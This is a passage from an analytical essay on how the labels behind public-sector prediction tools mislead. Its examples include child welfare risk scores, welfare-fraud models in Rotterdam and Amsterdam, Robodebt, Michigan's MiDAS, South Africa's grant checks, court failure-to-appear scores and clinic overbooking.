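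Children whose screeners had access to the score had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, though this could be chance ($p=0.068$). A combined index of six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower ($p=0.046$). The researchers chose the six components in advance but not the formula for combining them, though other formulas gave similar results. Vaithianathan and her colleagues built the tool and supported the study but did not write it.

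This is real evidence that showing staff a score trained on removals can protect children, but much weaker evidence that staff should follow the score, because these staff did not. With or without the tool, they investigated high-scoring children at about the same rate as low-scoring ones, and the total number of investigations did not rise. With the tool, investigations shifted towards children who were coming to harm, and the teams' notes suggest that the score prompted people to ask what had changed in a family with a known history.

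Grimon and Mills's explanation is that the model was trained to predict the level of risk, but workers may also have considered how much an investigation would help. In the invented example, workers would have noticed the eviction. The researchers' simulations suggest that following the algorithm alone would have produced worse results than combining it with staff judgment.

The trial also bears on the choice between the two Allegheny targets. Although injuries fell, the number of re-referrals did not change detectably. Calls from the police fell by 12.5 per cent and calls from education professionals rose by 7.6 per cent, but neither change was statistically significant. Grimon and Mills conclude that re-referral may be a noisy measure of children's welfare, which supports the decision to drop it as a target in Version 2. The trial was too small to detect even a large effect on removals.

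In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of recorded meetings in Douglas County, another Colorado county, where caseworkers discussed 207 reports, some of them with a similar tool. Workers ignored mid-range scores. When a score conflicted with their own view, they explained it away, often by saying that the algorithm put too much weight on the past. The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. Setting scores aside in these ways limits the harm from a bad target, but also the benefit from a good one.

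Allegheny's screeners use their judgement too, and were less likely to follow the tool when a technical fault produced some wrong scores. But the score has more influence there than in Colorado because the default is to investigate. Before the tool, reports involving Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports involving White children, and 6 points more likely at the same score. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the overall gap in investigations narrowed by 3.3 points after the county introduced the tool. The gap in removals within three months narrowed by 1.7 points, or 48 per cent. Most of the change in both gaps came from high-risk reports.

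This is good evidence against the fear that the tool would widen racial gaps in the agency's actions. The paper also argues that welfare improved for both Black and White children because both kinds of screening error became rarer. But it defines errors by later removals, so if the county screened out a child who then suffered harm at home and never entered foster care, the analysis counts the decision as correct. Two of the three authors also helped build the tool.

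An evaluation that the county commissioned from Stanford University shows how much removals depend on policy. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) compared about 20,000 children from the period of the placement-only version with about 31,000 from before any tool. They found modest improvements, such as that children whom the county screened out were less likely to come back in a report that led to services. Removals within 180 days of an investigation fell by 33.4 per cent (2.7 percentage points), but they also fell by 33.3 per cent for reports that the county must investigate by law, for which the score is not used.

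The evaluators could not separate the tool's effect from the effects of the policy changes that came with it or of the COVID-19 pandemic, and they note that nobody knows the true rate of maltreatment. The nearly identical falls suggest that something other than the score caused most of the decline. Unless the danger to children in both groups fell by a third in about four years, the county was removing fewer children at the same level of danger. Version 2 was trained on reports made between 2010 and 2014, so its probabilities reflect a period when the agency removed children more readily.

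Showing supervisors a risk score can also increase removals. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, in which supervisors who saw a score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care. Later reports of maltreatment fell, so some of those placements may have protected children, but reports could also have fallen because the children were no longer in the homes that people had been calling about. If an agency then trained its next model to predict placement, the additional placements would count as correct predictions, including any made only because a supervisor had seen a high score.

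## Fraud findings as the target: labels only for people who were checked

A child welfare agency can look up, for every child on a report, whether a court later ordered a placement, but a benefits office learns that a claim is wrong only when someone checks it. The office checks a small share of claims each year, so its fraud field is blank for nearly everyone. Researchers call these selective labels because the agency records the outcome only for the people it chose to examine.

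### What the blanks can hide

Let $C=1$ if the office checked a claim and $Y=1$ if the claim breaks the rules. For people with characteristics $X$,

$$P(Y=1\mid X)=P(C=1\mid X)\,P(Y=1\mid X,C=1)+P(C=0\mid X)\,P(Y=1\mid X,C=0)$$

The records supply every factor except the last, the rate of rule-breaking among people nobody checked. Suppose a city has 30,000 recipients, checks 1,000 of them and finds something wrong in 500 cases. The share of all claims that are wrong could then be anywhere from 1.7 per cent, if every unchecked claim is correct, to 98.3 per cent, if every unchecked claim is wrong. Neither extreme is believable, but nothing in the database alone rules them out.

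A developer still needs a label for each training case. Leaving out people the office never checked is more sensible than labeling them "no fraud", which would produce a model of who gets investigated and caught, much like a model of arrests. The model then estimates $P(Y=1\mid X,C=1)$, the share of past investigations of similar people that found fraud, and the office applies that estimate to everyone.

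Whether an investigation finds fraud depends partly on what prompted it. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, gives the example of anonymous tips that uncover more fraud than sweeps of a whole demographic group. Suppose that men and women break the rules equally often, and that investigators find a breach in 60 per cent of cases prompted by tips and 20 per cent of those prompted by sweeps. If 80 of 100 investigated women came from tips and 80 of 100 investigated men came from sweeps, investigators will record breaches by 52 women and 28 men. A model trained on these records will score women as nearly twice as risky as men.

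A held-out test will repeat the error because its cases come from the same investigations. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes the core difficulty as agencies evaluating a new system on data gathered under the decision process they want to improve.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that retraining a model only on selected cases can move it as far from the right model as its range of settings allows. The proof uses a small abstract example, restated here for a benefits office. Suppose every claim contains an error, 90 per cent of claimants rent ($x=-1$) and 10 per cent own their homes ($x=1$). The score is $\theta x$, with $\theta$ between 0 and some maximum $B$, and the office checks everyone who scores 0 or more.

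If the office knew the truth about all claims, the best permitted value would be $\theta=0$, which treats the two groups alike. But if $\theta$ starts even slightly above 0, the office checks only owners. It finds an error every time, and the next round of training pushes $\theta$ all the way to $B$. The model then rates owners as the greater risk as strongly as its limits allow, though nobody has checked any renters' claims. Valdrighi and colleagues made this example deliberately extreme, and most agencies also get some cases from tips or random draws. But nobody in the example changes their behaviour, so missing labels alone are enough to cause the failure.

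### Inside Rotterdam's model

The Dutch city of Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021 it ranked them with a model it built with the consultancy Accenture. The city referred people in the top 10 per cent for investigation and, in an average year, selected the roughly 1,000 people with the highest scores. Some only had to produce bank statements or proof of address. Investigators visited others at home and reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes to see who lived there.

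Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years obtaining the source code and the trained model. The city refused to release the training data on privacy grounds, then sent charts whose underlying code contained real rows of that data.

Rotterdam's model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, about 20 measures of language, and caseworkers' comments on attitude and physical appearance. It was a gradient boosting machine, a tree-based method that the tax audit researchers also tried. Each tree sorts people using up to nine questions, such as whether the person is a woman, and assigns a number according to the answers. The next tree is trained to correct the remaining errors. The model added the numbers from 500 trees and scaled the total to a score between 0 and 1.

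The model predicted a single field, with the values "yes fraud" and "no fraud", which was filled in only for people the city had already investigated. The city had found these people through random samples, anonymous tips, "theme" investigations of particular groups and the model's own earlier referrals. The city retrained the model every year, so the people one version selected became training examples for the next.

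About half of the people in the training data had a positive label, but when the city investigated people at random, it found something wrong in about 21 per cent of cases. The rates differ because investigators look where they expect to find something. Uneven selection is a more serious problem than this gap, which would do little harm if it only made all the scores too high. People under 27 made up 6.9 per cent of welfare recipients, but the training set included only 52 of them, compared with about 880 in a representative set of the same size.

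Yet age was by far the most important input. When Lighthouse Reports changed only people's ages, the average score rose from 0.45 for the oldest to 0.559 for the youngest. The model's strongest rule therefore gave the highest scores to the people about whom it had the least evidence. If some of the 52 came from a theme investigation of young men, they were also in the data because someone already suspected them.

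The model used 315 pieces of personal information, and the city's own evaluation found it 50 per cent better than random selection. If that refers to the share of investigations that find a breach, and the share under random selection is 21 per cent, the model's share would be 31.5 per cent. Of 1,000 people called in, about 315 would have something wrong with their benefit, compared with 210 under random selection, and the other 685 would not. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell, shown the model's error curve, called it "essentially random guessing", which is a harsher judgement than these figures support.

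### Fraud or a mistake on a form

The "yes fraud" label covered unintended breaches of the rules as well as deliberate ones. If no case involves both, the score estimates a sum:

$$P(\text{label}=1\mid X)=P(\text{fraud}\mid X)+P(\text{mistake}\mid X)$$

The ranking will mostly reflect whichever is more common and easier to predict, fraud or honest mistakes. Honest mistakes are probably easier to predict, because many of their causes, such as poor Dutch or a complicated household, are in the welfare file, whereas people who commit fraud try to hide it.

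| Recipients (invented figures) | Deliberate fraud | Honest mistakes | Share labelled "yes fraud" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 who manage paperwork easily | 50 | 50 | 10% |
| 1,000 who struggle with forms | 30 | 270 | 30% |

The city has time for 1,000 investigations, and it follows the scores and calls in everyone who struggles with forms. It records 300 breaches, three times as many as it would have found in the other group. Its managers have good reason to think the model works, but the city has caught 30 fraudsters when it could have caught 50.

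Rotterdam's scores are consistent with this. The model flagged people 2.2 times as often in copies of the data where everyone had poor Dutch as in copies where everyone had good Dutch. People with financial difficulties were more than twice as likely to be among the highest scorers as people without them. But the city never released the labels, so outsiders can't tell how many of the recorded breaches were mistakes, or whether these groups really made more mistakes.

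The city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, published a critical report, *gekleurde technologie* (2021), and the city accepted all its recommendations. One newspaper ran a headline about the report saying, in effect, that people who could not read or write well might be benefit fraudsters. Members of the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, asked whether inputs such as low literacy might indirectly bring ethnic background into the model.

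In its reply to the Tweede Kamer (2021), the government passed on the city's view that the algorithm does not detect fraud but estimates the risk of it. In the next sentence, it described the model as estimating the chance that something is wrong with the lawfulness of a benefit. The government treated these as the same quantity, but they are different, and the whole dispute is about that difference.

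Rotterdam does have a reason to use a label that includes mistakes. The law requires welfare recipients to report changes in their finances and living situation. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it wanted to find unreported changes quickly, because the longer an error runs, the more unpleasant the outcome for the person. A Gemeente Rotterdam council document adds that a re-examination also looks at the person's circumstances and whether they need support. If that is the aim, the label is the right one, and a model that finds people who struggle with forms is working as intended.

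The argument would be stronger if the city's response had fit its aim. Someone who misread a form needs a phone call and perhaps an interpreter, but Rotterdam put people with high scores through a process that could end in large repayments or the loss of the benefit. Some of those cases began with small errors. A merged label can support an offer of help or an early correction, but it is a bad basis for suspicion because most of the cases it predicts may be innocent.

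The city changed the model's inputs four times before it stopped using the model in 2021. Removing a language input can make the sum harder to predict, but it doesn't correct the mistakes in the label.

### French and Dutch family benefits

Two national systems also covered more than fraud. France's family benefits agency, CNAF, scores households for the risk that it has overpaid them. An overpayment can result from a lie, a late declaration or a misunderstanding of the rules by the claimant. CNAF confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias.

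The Dutch tax authority's model for childcare benefits learned from past applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect, and estimated the risk that a new application was incorrect. The Dutch data protection authority criticised the use of applicants' Dutch or non-Dutch nationality in the model. Parents singled out by the tax authority could be told to repay the full benefit over a small error or a missing document. The tax authority wrongly treated thousands of families as fraudsters in what became the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

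Lighthouse Reports notes that the extent of the model's role remains unclear, since the tax authority chose parents for investigation by several methods. The authority's policy did much of the damage by punishing mistakes as if they were fraud. A model trained on a target that does not separate the two selects people for investigation under such a policy, and the official who opens the file cannot tell from the selection which kind of case it is.

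### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried much harder than Rotterdam. When Lighthouse Reports asked for its documents in January 2023, the city handed them over at once, and it later ran the journalists' tests on its own data. The city had three aims for its model, which scored welfare applications: fewer investigations with more of them ending in rejection, no bias against vulnerable groups, and better results than its caseworkers got.

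The model used 15 inputs, none of which recorded a person's gender or ethnic background, and a method that lets staff see how each input changes the score. Its label, "investigation worthy", meant that staff thought an application deserved a closer look, which is one step further from fraud than Rotterdam's label. The city admitted that staff applied the label subjectively.

Here too the training cases came from past investigations. More than 50 per cent had a positive label, whereas the ordinary process flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The city sent every application with a score above 0.56 to an investigator. Suppose that 7 per cent is the true share, that the training share is exactly half, and that the two kinds of applicant otherwise look the same in both populations. A score of 0.56 then corresponds to odds of

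$$\frac{0.56}{0.44}\times\frac{0.07}{0.93}\approx 0.096$$

or a chance of about 9 per cent. An official who read 0.56 as "more likely than not" would be badly misled. A higher threshold would reduce the number of people flagged, though it would leave their order unchanged.

To measure bias, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The results for the original model show why there is no single answer to whether it was biased.

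| Original Amsterdam model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants do worse than Dutch applicants on every row except the last, where Dutch applicants do worse. The figures imply that about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants in these data counted as investigation worthy, compared with 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants. No realistic model can equalise all the measures when recorded rates differ like this, as the dispute over the COMPAS score had already shown.

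Amsterdam wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it openly made the defensible choice to equalise the number of wrongly flagged applicants as a share of everyone in each group. It then reweighted the training data. Among cases labelled investigation worthy, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to others, and it did the reverse among the remaining cases. Before the change, the model wrongly flagged applicants with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western nationalities. Afterwards the two shares were nearly equal, although the gap between parents and other applicants had grown.

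From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications, this time with real consequences. The bias reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 per cent more often than men. It also led to more investigations, but the share that were justified hardly changed. In late November 2023 the city announced it was shelving the project.

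Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low, but finds the reversal harder to explain. One possible reason is that the weights balanced a sample of people the city had previously investigated, and may not have balanced the pilot, which covered everyone who applied. The pilot lasted only three months, so chance may also have contributed.

### Why a fairness correction leaves the label as it was

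Even if the pilot had succeeded and the groups' error shares had stayed equal, the city would still have had to ask what counted as an error.

Suppose staff label 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants as worth investigating. The groups may really differ, or it may be that 40 people in each group deserve a closer look and staff wrongly suspected another 20 non-Western applicants. The labels are the same in both cases, so any correction calculated from them will be the same too, even though the two cases call for opposite treatment. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* states more generally that nobody can tell from observational data alone whether a gap between groups comes from biased labels or from real differences.

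Now suppose staff did wrongly suspect those 20 people. Reweighting so that half of each group counts as positive gives each positively labelled non-Western applicant a weight of $50/60$, or 0.83. The 40 correct labels then add up to 33.3 and the 20 wrong ones to 16.7, so a third of the group's positive labels by weight are still wrong, the same share as before the correction. The model still learns whatever made staff suspicious of those 20 people, though their labels count slightly less.

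The fairness measure has the same defect. A model that copied the staff labels exactly would have no recorded false positives in either group, so it would pass Amsterdam's test. It would also flag 20 innocent people, all from one group, but the test would count those flags as correct because staff had labeled these people investigation worthy.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a decision maker who needs outcomes to measure fairness has them only for people selected earlier. Comparing how often a system flags each group requires no outcomes, but it cannot show whether the flags were right. Amsterdam's re-examinations improved on the usual practice because experts looked again instead of relying on the old labels, but they were still judging whether a case was worth investigating.

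Some agencies do not keep the records needed to attempt even this. Amnesty International asked Denmark's welfare agency for the outcomes of cases that its fraud models had marked as high risk. According to GIJN's *How We Did It*, the agency replied that it consistently overwrites this information and stores no history.

### Australia's averaged incomes

A system can also do great harm by taking a field at face value, even if it doesn't learn from it. The best known example is Robodebt, the common name for an Australian scheme to recover overpaid benefits. Services Australia, which ran the scheme under several official names, dates its pilot to early 2015 and its end to late 2019.

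Welfare recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, because each fortnight's benefit depended on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office held figures from employers, often for a whole year. When the two disagreed, the agency asked the recipient to explain. If the recipient did not reply or could not account for the difference, the agency divided the employer's total evenly over the fortnights in the period. Self-Employed Australia reproduces the royal commission's description of this step, which officials also called "smoothing" or "apportioning".

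Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses the job and lives on benefits for 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The employer has entered the whole year as the period of employment. Averaging turns the $26,000 into $1,000 for each of 26 fortnights, so the person appears to have hidden $1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100, the computer calculates a debt of $5,850, although the person owes nothing and both records were accurate.

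Averaging works only for people whose earnings never change. Peter Whiteford, a social security researcher who had warned about averaging in 2017, examined government data for the royal commission. ANU's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* reports his finding that almost nobody's earnings were completely stable. Parliament had amended social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage part-time and casual work, so the scheme miscalculated the irregular earnings that government policy had promoted.

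In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts based on averaging alone. Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) records that a class action settlement followed in 2020, along with a decision to reduce to zero every debt based even partly on averaging. The report made 57 recommendations, including that the agency design its processes around the people they are meant to serve.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

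Michigan went further and automated the accusation of fraud. Its unemployment agency launched MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The software compared claimants' reports with employers' reports and treated a mismatch as a sign of fraud. It could also spread a claimant's quarterly earnings over weeks when they had not worked. It sent questionnaires, many to online accounts that people no longer used, and counted a missing answer against the claimant.

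Fraud requires intent, but neither set of records has a field for it. MiDAS in effect used a failure to reply as a proxy for intent, much as the Internal Revenue Service treated unanswered audit letters as noncompliance. The state later reviewed about 22,000 findings that the computer had made without human involvement and reversed 93 per cent of them.

### South Africa's bank deposits

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to adults with almost no income. People apply online, and the social security agency checks each application against government databases and the applicant's bank deposits. An applicant whose deposits exceed R624 does not qualify for the month of the check.

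The rules refer to "income" and "financial support", but the bank check measures money coming in. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) mentions deposits that are temporary loans or that the applicant receives on someone else's behalf. A woman whose sister sends her R700 to buy school shoes for a nephew has no more to live on than before, but she fails the check.

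The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the system in the High Court in Pretoria. In January 2025, Judge Leonard Twala (2025) found both checks unconstitutional in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*. The judge held that income means money a person regularly receives for work or from investments, which excludes one-off payments and gifts. Both sides accepted that the government databases were unreliable. People stayed on the student aid or unemployment insurance lists after leaving those schemes, and the state expected applicants to correct its records.

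The applicants relied on research estimating that employment data one to two years out of date would lead the agency to reject about 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. People who appealed a rejection could not submit new evidence, so an appeal mostly meant running the same fields again. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that, at the 2026 appeal hearing, the challengers put the databases' error rate at 33 per cent and the share of rejected appeals at 99 per cent. These are one side's figures, but a 99 per cent rejection rate would be weak evidence of the original decisions' accuracy if appellants could not show what a deposit was for.

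The social development department, quoted by Daily Maverick (2026), defended bank verification as "one of the most effective and accurate mechanisms" for learning an applicant's means in a given month. The Treasury told the High Court that no other method could prove income as reliably, and that a scheme of this size needs safeguards against fraud and waste. This concern is reasonable, because people who earn cash or hide an income would pass a test that relied only on their own word. The judge accepted that abuse was a risk but concluded that the state was using the checks to hold down the number of recipients. The state had estimated that 18.3 million people were eligible but budgeted for 10.5 million.

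The government appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, the Treasury warned that the wider grant could cost up to R139 billion a year (Damons, 2026, *South Africa: Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). The Supreme Court of Appeal had not ruled by 25 November, when officials told parliament that the wait was holding up a permanent income support policy (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). Meanwhile, about 8 million people receive the grant.

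These rule-based systems were crude, which made them easier to challenge. A claimant could point to a single deposit, or to the weeks without work, and show a court where the calculation went wrong. Nobody could do that with Rotterdam's model, which had 500 trees and 315 inputs. But a high score in Rotterdam only led to an investigation, in which a person could notice that the score was wrong. The Australian and Michigan systems turned a mismatch straight into a debt or a finding of fraud.

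### The case for targeting, and the British test

Random checking still burdens people who have committed no breach. At Rotterdam's rate of 21 per cent, an office that picks recipients at random must make 1,000 checks to find 210 breaches, and the other 790 checks find none. If a model really raises the rate to 32 per cent, about 667 checks are enough, so 333 fewer people get a letter or a visit. Finding an error in its second month rather than its second year also leaves the claimant with a smaller debt. These benefits are real if the label records what the agency cares about and the higher rate holds among people it has not checked before. Rotterdam's random investigations could have tested the second condition, much as random tax audits did in the United States.

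Governments also face pressure to show savings. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has committed to gross savings of £14.6 billion from fraud, error and debt activity by the end of 2030–31. Its October 2026 answer in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) set out these plans and put benefit fraud at 2.2 per cent, down from a peak of 3.0 per cent in 2021–22.

Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked how many claims AI or machine learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals staff had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristics such as sex and race. The department replied that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" and gave no figures.

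Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to choose claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. The report is consistent with the October answer because a Targeted Case Review checks whether a claim is accurate and is not itself a fraud investigation. The word "directly" allows for staff to pass a case on if a review finds something suspicious.

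The label for such a model could have the same problem as Rotterdam's. The department describes these reviews as checks on claims "at risk of being incorrect", and a Universal Credit payment can be incorrect because the claimant lied, the claimant made a mistake or the department made a mistake. If all three have the same label in the training data, the model could give some of its highest scores to people whose payments the department got wrong.

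## Missed appointments and closed cases: one code for different events

Like a fraud label that also covers honest mistakes, a single code for missed appointments or closed cases often covers events with quite different causes, because staff mostly need to know whether someone turned up or whether a file still needs work. A clerk rescheduling a hearing needs to know only that the defendant was absent. A model trained on that code treats absence as a single tendency that varies from person to person.

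Suppose a person with characteristics $x$ can miss an appointment for several reasons, and let $p_k(x)$ be the chance that they miss it for reason $k$. Suppose also that remedy $r$ prevents a share $e_{rk}$ of the absences with that cause. Then

$$P(\text{missed}\mid x)=\sum_k p_k(x),\qquad \text{reduction from remedy } r=\sum_k p_k(x)\,e_{rk}$$

The model estimates the total chance that a defendant will miss court, but an agency choosing a remedy needs to know how much the remedy would reduce that chance. Take two defendants who each have a 30 per cent chance of missing court. The first has a 27 per cent chance of forgetting and a 3 per cent chance of staying away on purpose, and for the second the figures are reversed. If a text message halves the chance of forgetting but has no effect on deliberate absence, it lowers the first defendant's risk to 16.5 per cent and the second's only to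 28.5 per cent. Both defendants have the same score, so a judge cannot tell from it which one a text would help more.

### What counts as a failure to appear

Many American courts use the Public Safety Assessment, a points-based tool that estimates whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested before trial. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) counts a missed hearing as a failure to appear only if the court responds, for example by issuing a warrant.

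Staff who fill in the assessment may use only administrative data, so they must count an absence even if the person says they were in hospital at the time, though staff may mention this to the judge. They must also count an absence if no record shows that the summons arrived. If a court lists two of someone's cases before the same judge at the same hour, missing that one appearance counts as two failures.

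Past failures to appear account for 5 of the 7 possible points for the risk of missing court in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). One failure in the last two years adds 2 points, and two or more add 4. Suppose someone with no convictions was in hospital on the morning a court had listed two cases against them, and the court later dismissed both. If the police arrest them again within two years, the person starts with 4 points, which the tool converts to a 4 on its scale of 1 to 6. The score would have been 3 if the court had listed only one case that morning, and 1 if the person had not been in hospital.

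The definitions are strict because researchers tested the tool with them, and a clerk who excused some absences would be scoring something the researchers had not tested. But how the definition applies still depends on what courts do. Kennedy, Blair and Wosje (2022), in *Court Nonappearance and New Case Filings*, note that some judges issue a warrant immediately, while others wait until the end of the session or allow a grace period. A defendant whose bus is an hour late may therefore have a failure to appear recorded in one courtroom but not in another.

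Longer cases also make a recorded failure more likely, because the tool's outcome is whether a defendant misses at least one hearing. If each hearing carries an independent 5 per cent risk, 19 per cent of defendants will miss at least one of four hearings and 34 per cent at least one of eight. Defendants often have little say in how many hearings there are. *Systemic Failure to Appear in Court*, which uses ten years of records from Philadelphia, found that an essential witness or private lawyer missed at least one hearing in 53 per cent of cases, compared with 19 per cent for defendants. When a police officer fails to turn up and the court has to set another date, the extra hearing increases the defendant's chance of missing at least one.

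### Flight, avoidance and forgetting

Judges traditionally fear the defendant who runs away. In *Defining Flight Risk* (2018), the legal scholar Lauryn Gouldin separates people who flee the area from people who stay but persistently avoid the court. A third group misses court dates in ways the court could have prevented fairly easily or can remedy at low cost. The groups differ in intent and in how hard they are to find, and they call for different kinds of supervision. Risk tools treat all three alike, and many judges call them all "flight risk".

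Among felony defendants released before trial in 2009, 17 per cent missed at least one hearing, but only 3 per cent were still missing a year later. A tool trained on 1,000 such defendants to predict missed hearings would have about 170 positive labels. About 30 would belong to people still missing after a year, and about 140 to people who came back or were caught before then. The 30 is not an exact count of those who fled, because some people who flee are caught within the year.

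The reasons people give for missing court include work, childcare, lost paperwork and fear of the justice system. The Nation (2026) describes a mother of four in DuPage County, Illinois, who forgot her court date while busy with her children, and the court issued a warrant for her arrest. Some penalties probably make the next absence more likely. Kennedy and colleagues report that North Carolina takes away the driving privileges of people who miss court over a traffic offence, and that one in ten residents of driving age cannot legally drive as a result.

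Brough, Freedman and colleagues (2021), in *Can Transportation Subsidies Reduce Failures to Appear in Criminal Court?*, tested whether subsidising public transport would reduce missed court dates in Seattle. The most generous version of their trial gave defendants two to three months of free travel, and they found little evidence that it helped. Transport may matter more in places with few buses, but the trial shows the risk of guessing at causes from a list of plausible ones.

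### The New York summons experiments

The best evidence on forgetting comes from New York City, which issued about 256,000 summonses requiring a court appearance in 2015, for offences such as drinking in public. About 40 per cent of recipients missed their date, and each absence led to an arrest warrant. For a long time the city told people the date only on the summons. The date appeared near the bottom of the form, below details about the officer, and the warning about the warrant appeared only on the back.

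Fishbane, Ouss and Shah, in *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (2020), helped the city redesign the form, with the date and place at the top and, on the front, a bold warning about the warrant. Police officers switched to the new form between March and August 2016, usually when they had used up their old pad. The researchers compared people who got an officer's last old forms with people who got the same officer's first new ones. The two groups had similar offences and court histories, so the form is the most likely cause of any difference. Failures to appear fell by 6.2 percentage points, from 47 per cent.

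In the second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 23,243 people who had given the officer a mobile number to receive either no texts or one of three sets of texts, sent seven, three and one days before the hearing. Everyone in this experiment had the new form.

| Text messages | Missed court | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9% | |
| Prompts to make a plan for attending | 31.9% | −6.0 points |
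| Reminder of the consequences | 29.0% | −8.9 points |
| Both | 28.0% | −9.9 points |

A laboratory test helps explain the first result. Researchers asked 725 New Yorkers to imagine receiving a summons, gave them a short unrelated task, and then asked for the court date. Of those shown the old form, 19 per cent remembered the date, compared with 38 per cent of those shown the new one. Many defendants who received the old form may never have taken in when they were due in court.

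Fishbane and colleagues estimate that the two measures prevented at least 30,000 warrants in about three years. Courts dismiss the cases of roughly two thirds of the people who turn up, so about 20,000 people had their case dismissed instead of living with an open warrant. Even with the best messages, 28 per cent of people missed court. The experiment does not show how many of them were avoiding court and how many had a problem that a text does not solve.

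When a score leaves out the cause of an event, readers tend to assume one. In another experiment, 63 per cent of members of the public preferred reminders or clearer forms to stiffer penalties. The share rose to 82 per cent when they first had to write down one way a person might miss court by accident. Writing down a reason for missing it on purpose made almost no difference, which suggests that they had already assumed intent. Among prosecutors, defence lawyers and other professionals, 89 per cent preferred reminders or clearer forms, though the researchers acknowledge that this sample may have been unusually keen on reform.

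### When a reminder changes the label

If a court can prevent a fifth of failures to appear by sending texts, its record of those failures partly reflects how well it communicates. *Automated reminders reduce incarceration for missed court dates* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in more serious cases. The study randomly assigned about half of 5,709 public defender clients in Santa Clara County, California, to receive reminders. Reminders reduced the share of clients who received a warrant at the first hearing from 12.1 to 9.7 per cent, and the share jailed over a missed date from 6.6 to 5.2 per cent.

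Nearly half of American counties now send court reminders or plan to. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues point out that many risk tools were trained on hearings without reminders, so they may overestimate today's risk of a missed hearing. If the risk had fallen by the same proportion for everyone, a court could scale the scores down.

The New York results suggest that it did not. In an exploratory analysis, texts cut failures by 12.5 percentage points among people from the poorest fifth of neighbourhoods and by 6.4 points among everyone else. These were relative falls of 27 and 19 per cent, so the failure rates without texts must have been about 46 and 34 per cent. The texts reduced the gap between the groups from about 12 points to about 6. About half of the difference a model would have learned between poor and other neighbourhoods depended on whether the court sent a text.

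New records can mislead in the other direction. Among people in New York who gave the police no phone number, 40.8 per cent missed court, compared with 37.9 per cent of those who gave a number but got no texts. Once the court started texting, the rate among people with numbers fell to 29.9 per cent and the gap grew from 3 points to 11, although the people without numbers had done nothing differently. In a model trained on the later records, a missing number would be a much stronger predictor of missing court. Residents of neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic people were less likely to have given a number, perhaps because they distrusted the police or because officers did not ask.

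A court also cannot use a correction from elsewhere. In the earlier trials of text reminders that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues list, results ranged from a 39 per cent reduction in missed arraignments to a slight increase in warrants that could have been due to chance.

### Overbooking the patients who may not come

Clinics also predict who will miss an appointment, but many respond in a way that does nothing to help the person attend. An absent patient leaves a doctor idle, so the clinic books two people into the same slot and hopes that one will stay away. Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI*, describe how this works. A model estimates each patient's chance of turning up, then a second program searches for the schedule $s$ with the lowest "schedule cost", a weighted sum of the patients' total waiting time $W$, the doctor's idle time $I$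 and the doctor's overtime $V$:

$$\min_s\; a\,W(s)+b\,I(s)+c\,V(s)$$

Suppose a clinic has three half-hour slots for four patients. Two have a 90 per cent chance of coming and two a 60 per cent chance. If the clinic books the two reliable patients into the last slot together, both will turn up 81 per cent of the time and one will have to wait. If it books the other two together, this happens only 36 per cent of the time. The clinic therefore gives each reliable patient their own slot and makes the other two share.

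The clinic puts two patients in the shared slot because the model predicts that they are likely to miss their appointments. A patient who does come has a 60 per cent chance of finding the other one there. If the clinic sees them in random order, that patient waits 9 minutes on average, while the reliable patients do not wait at all.

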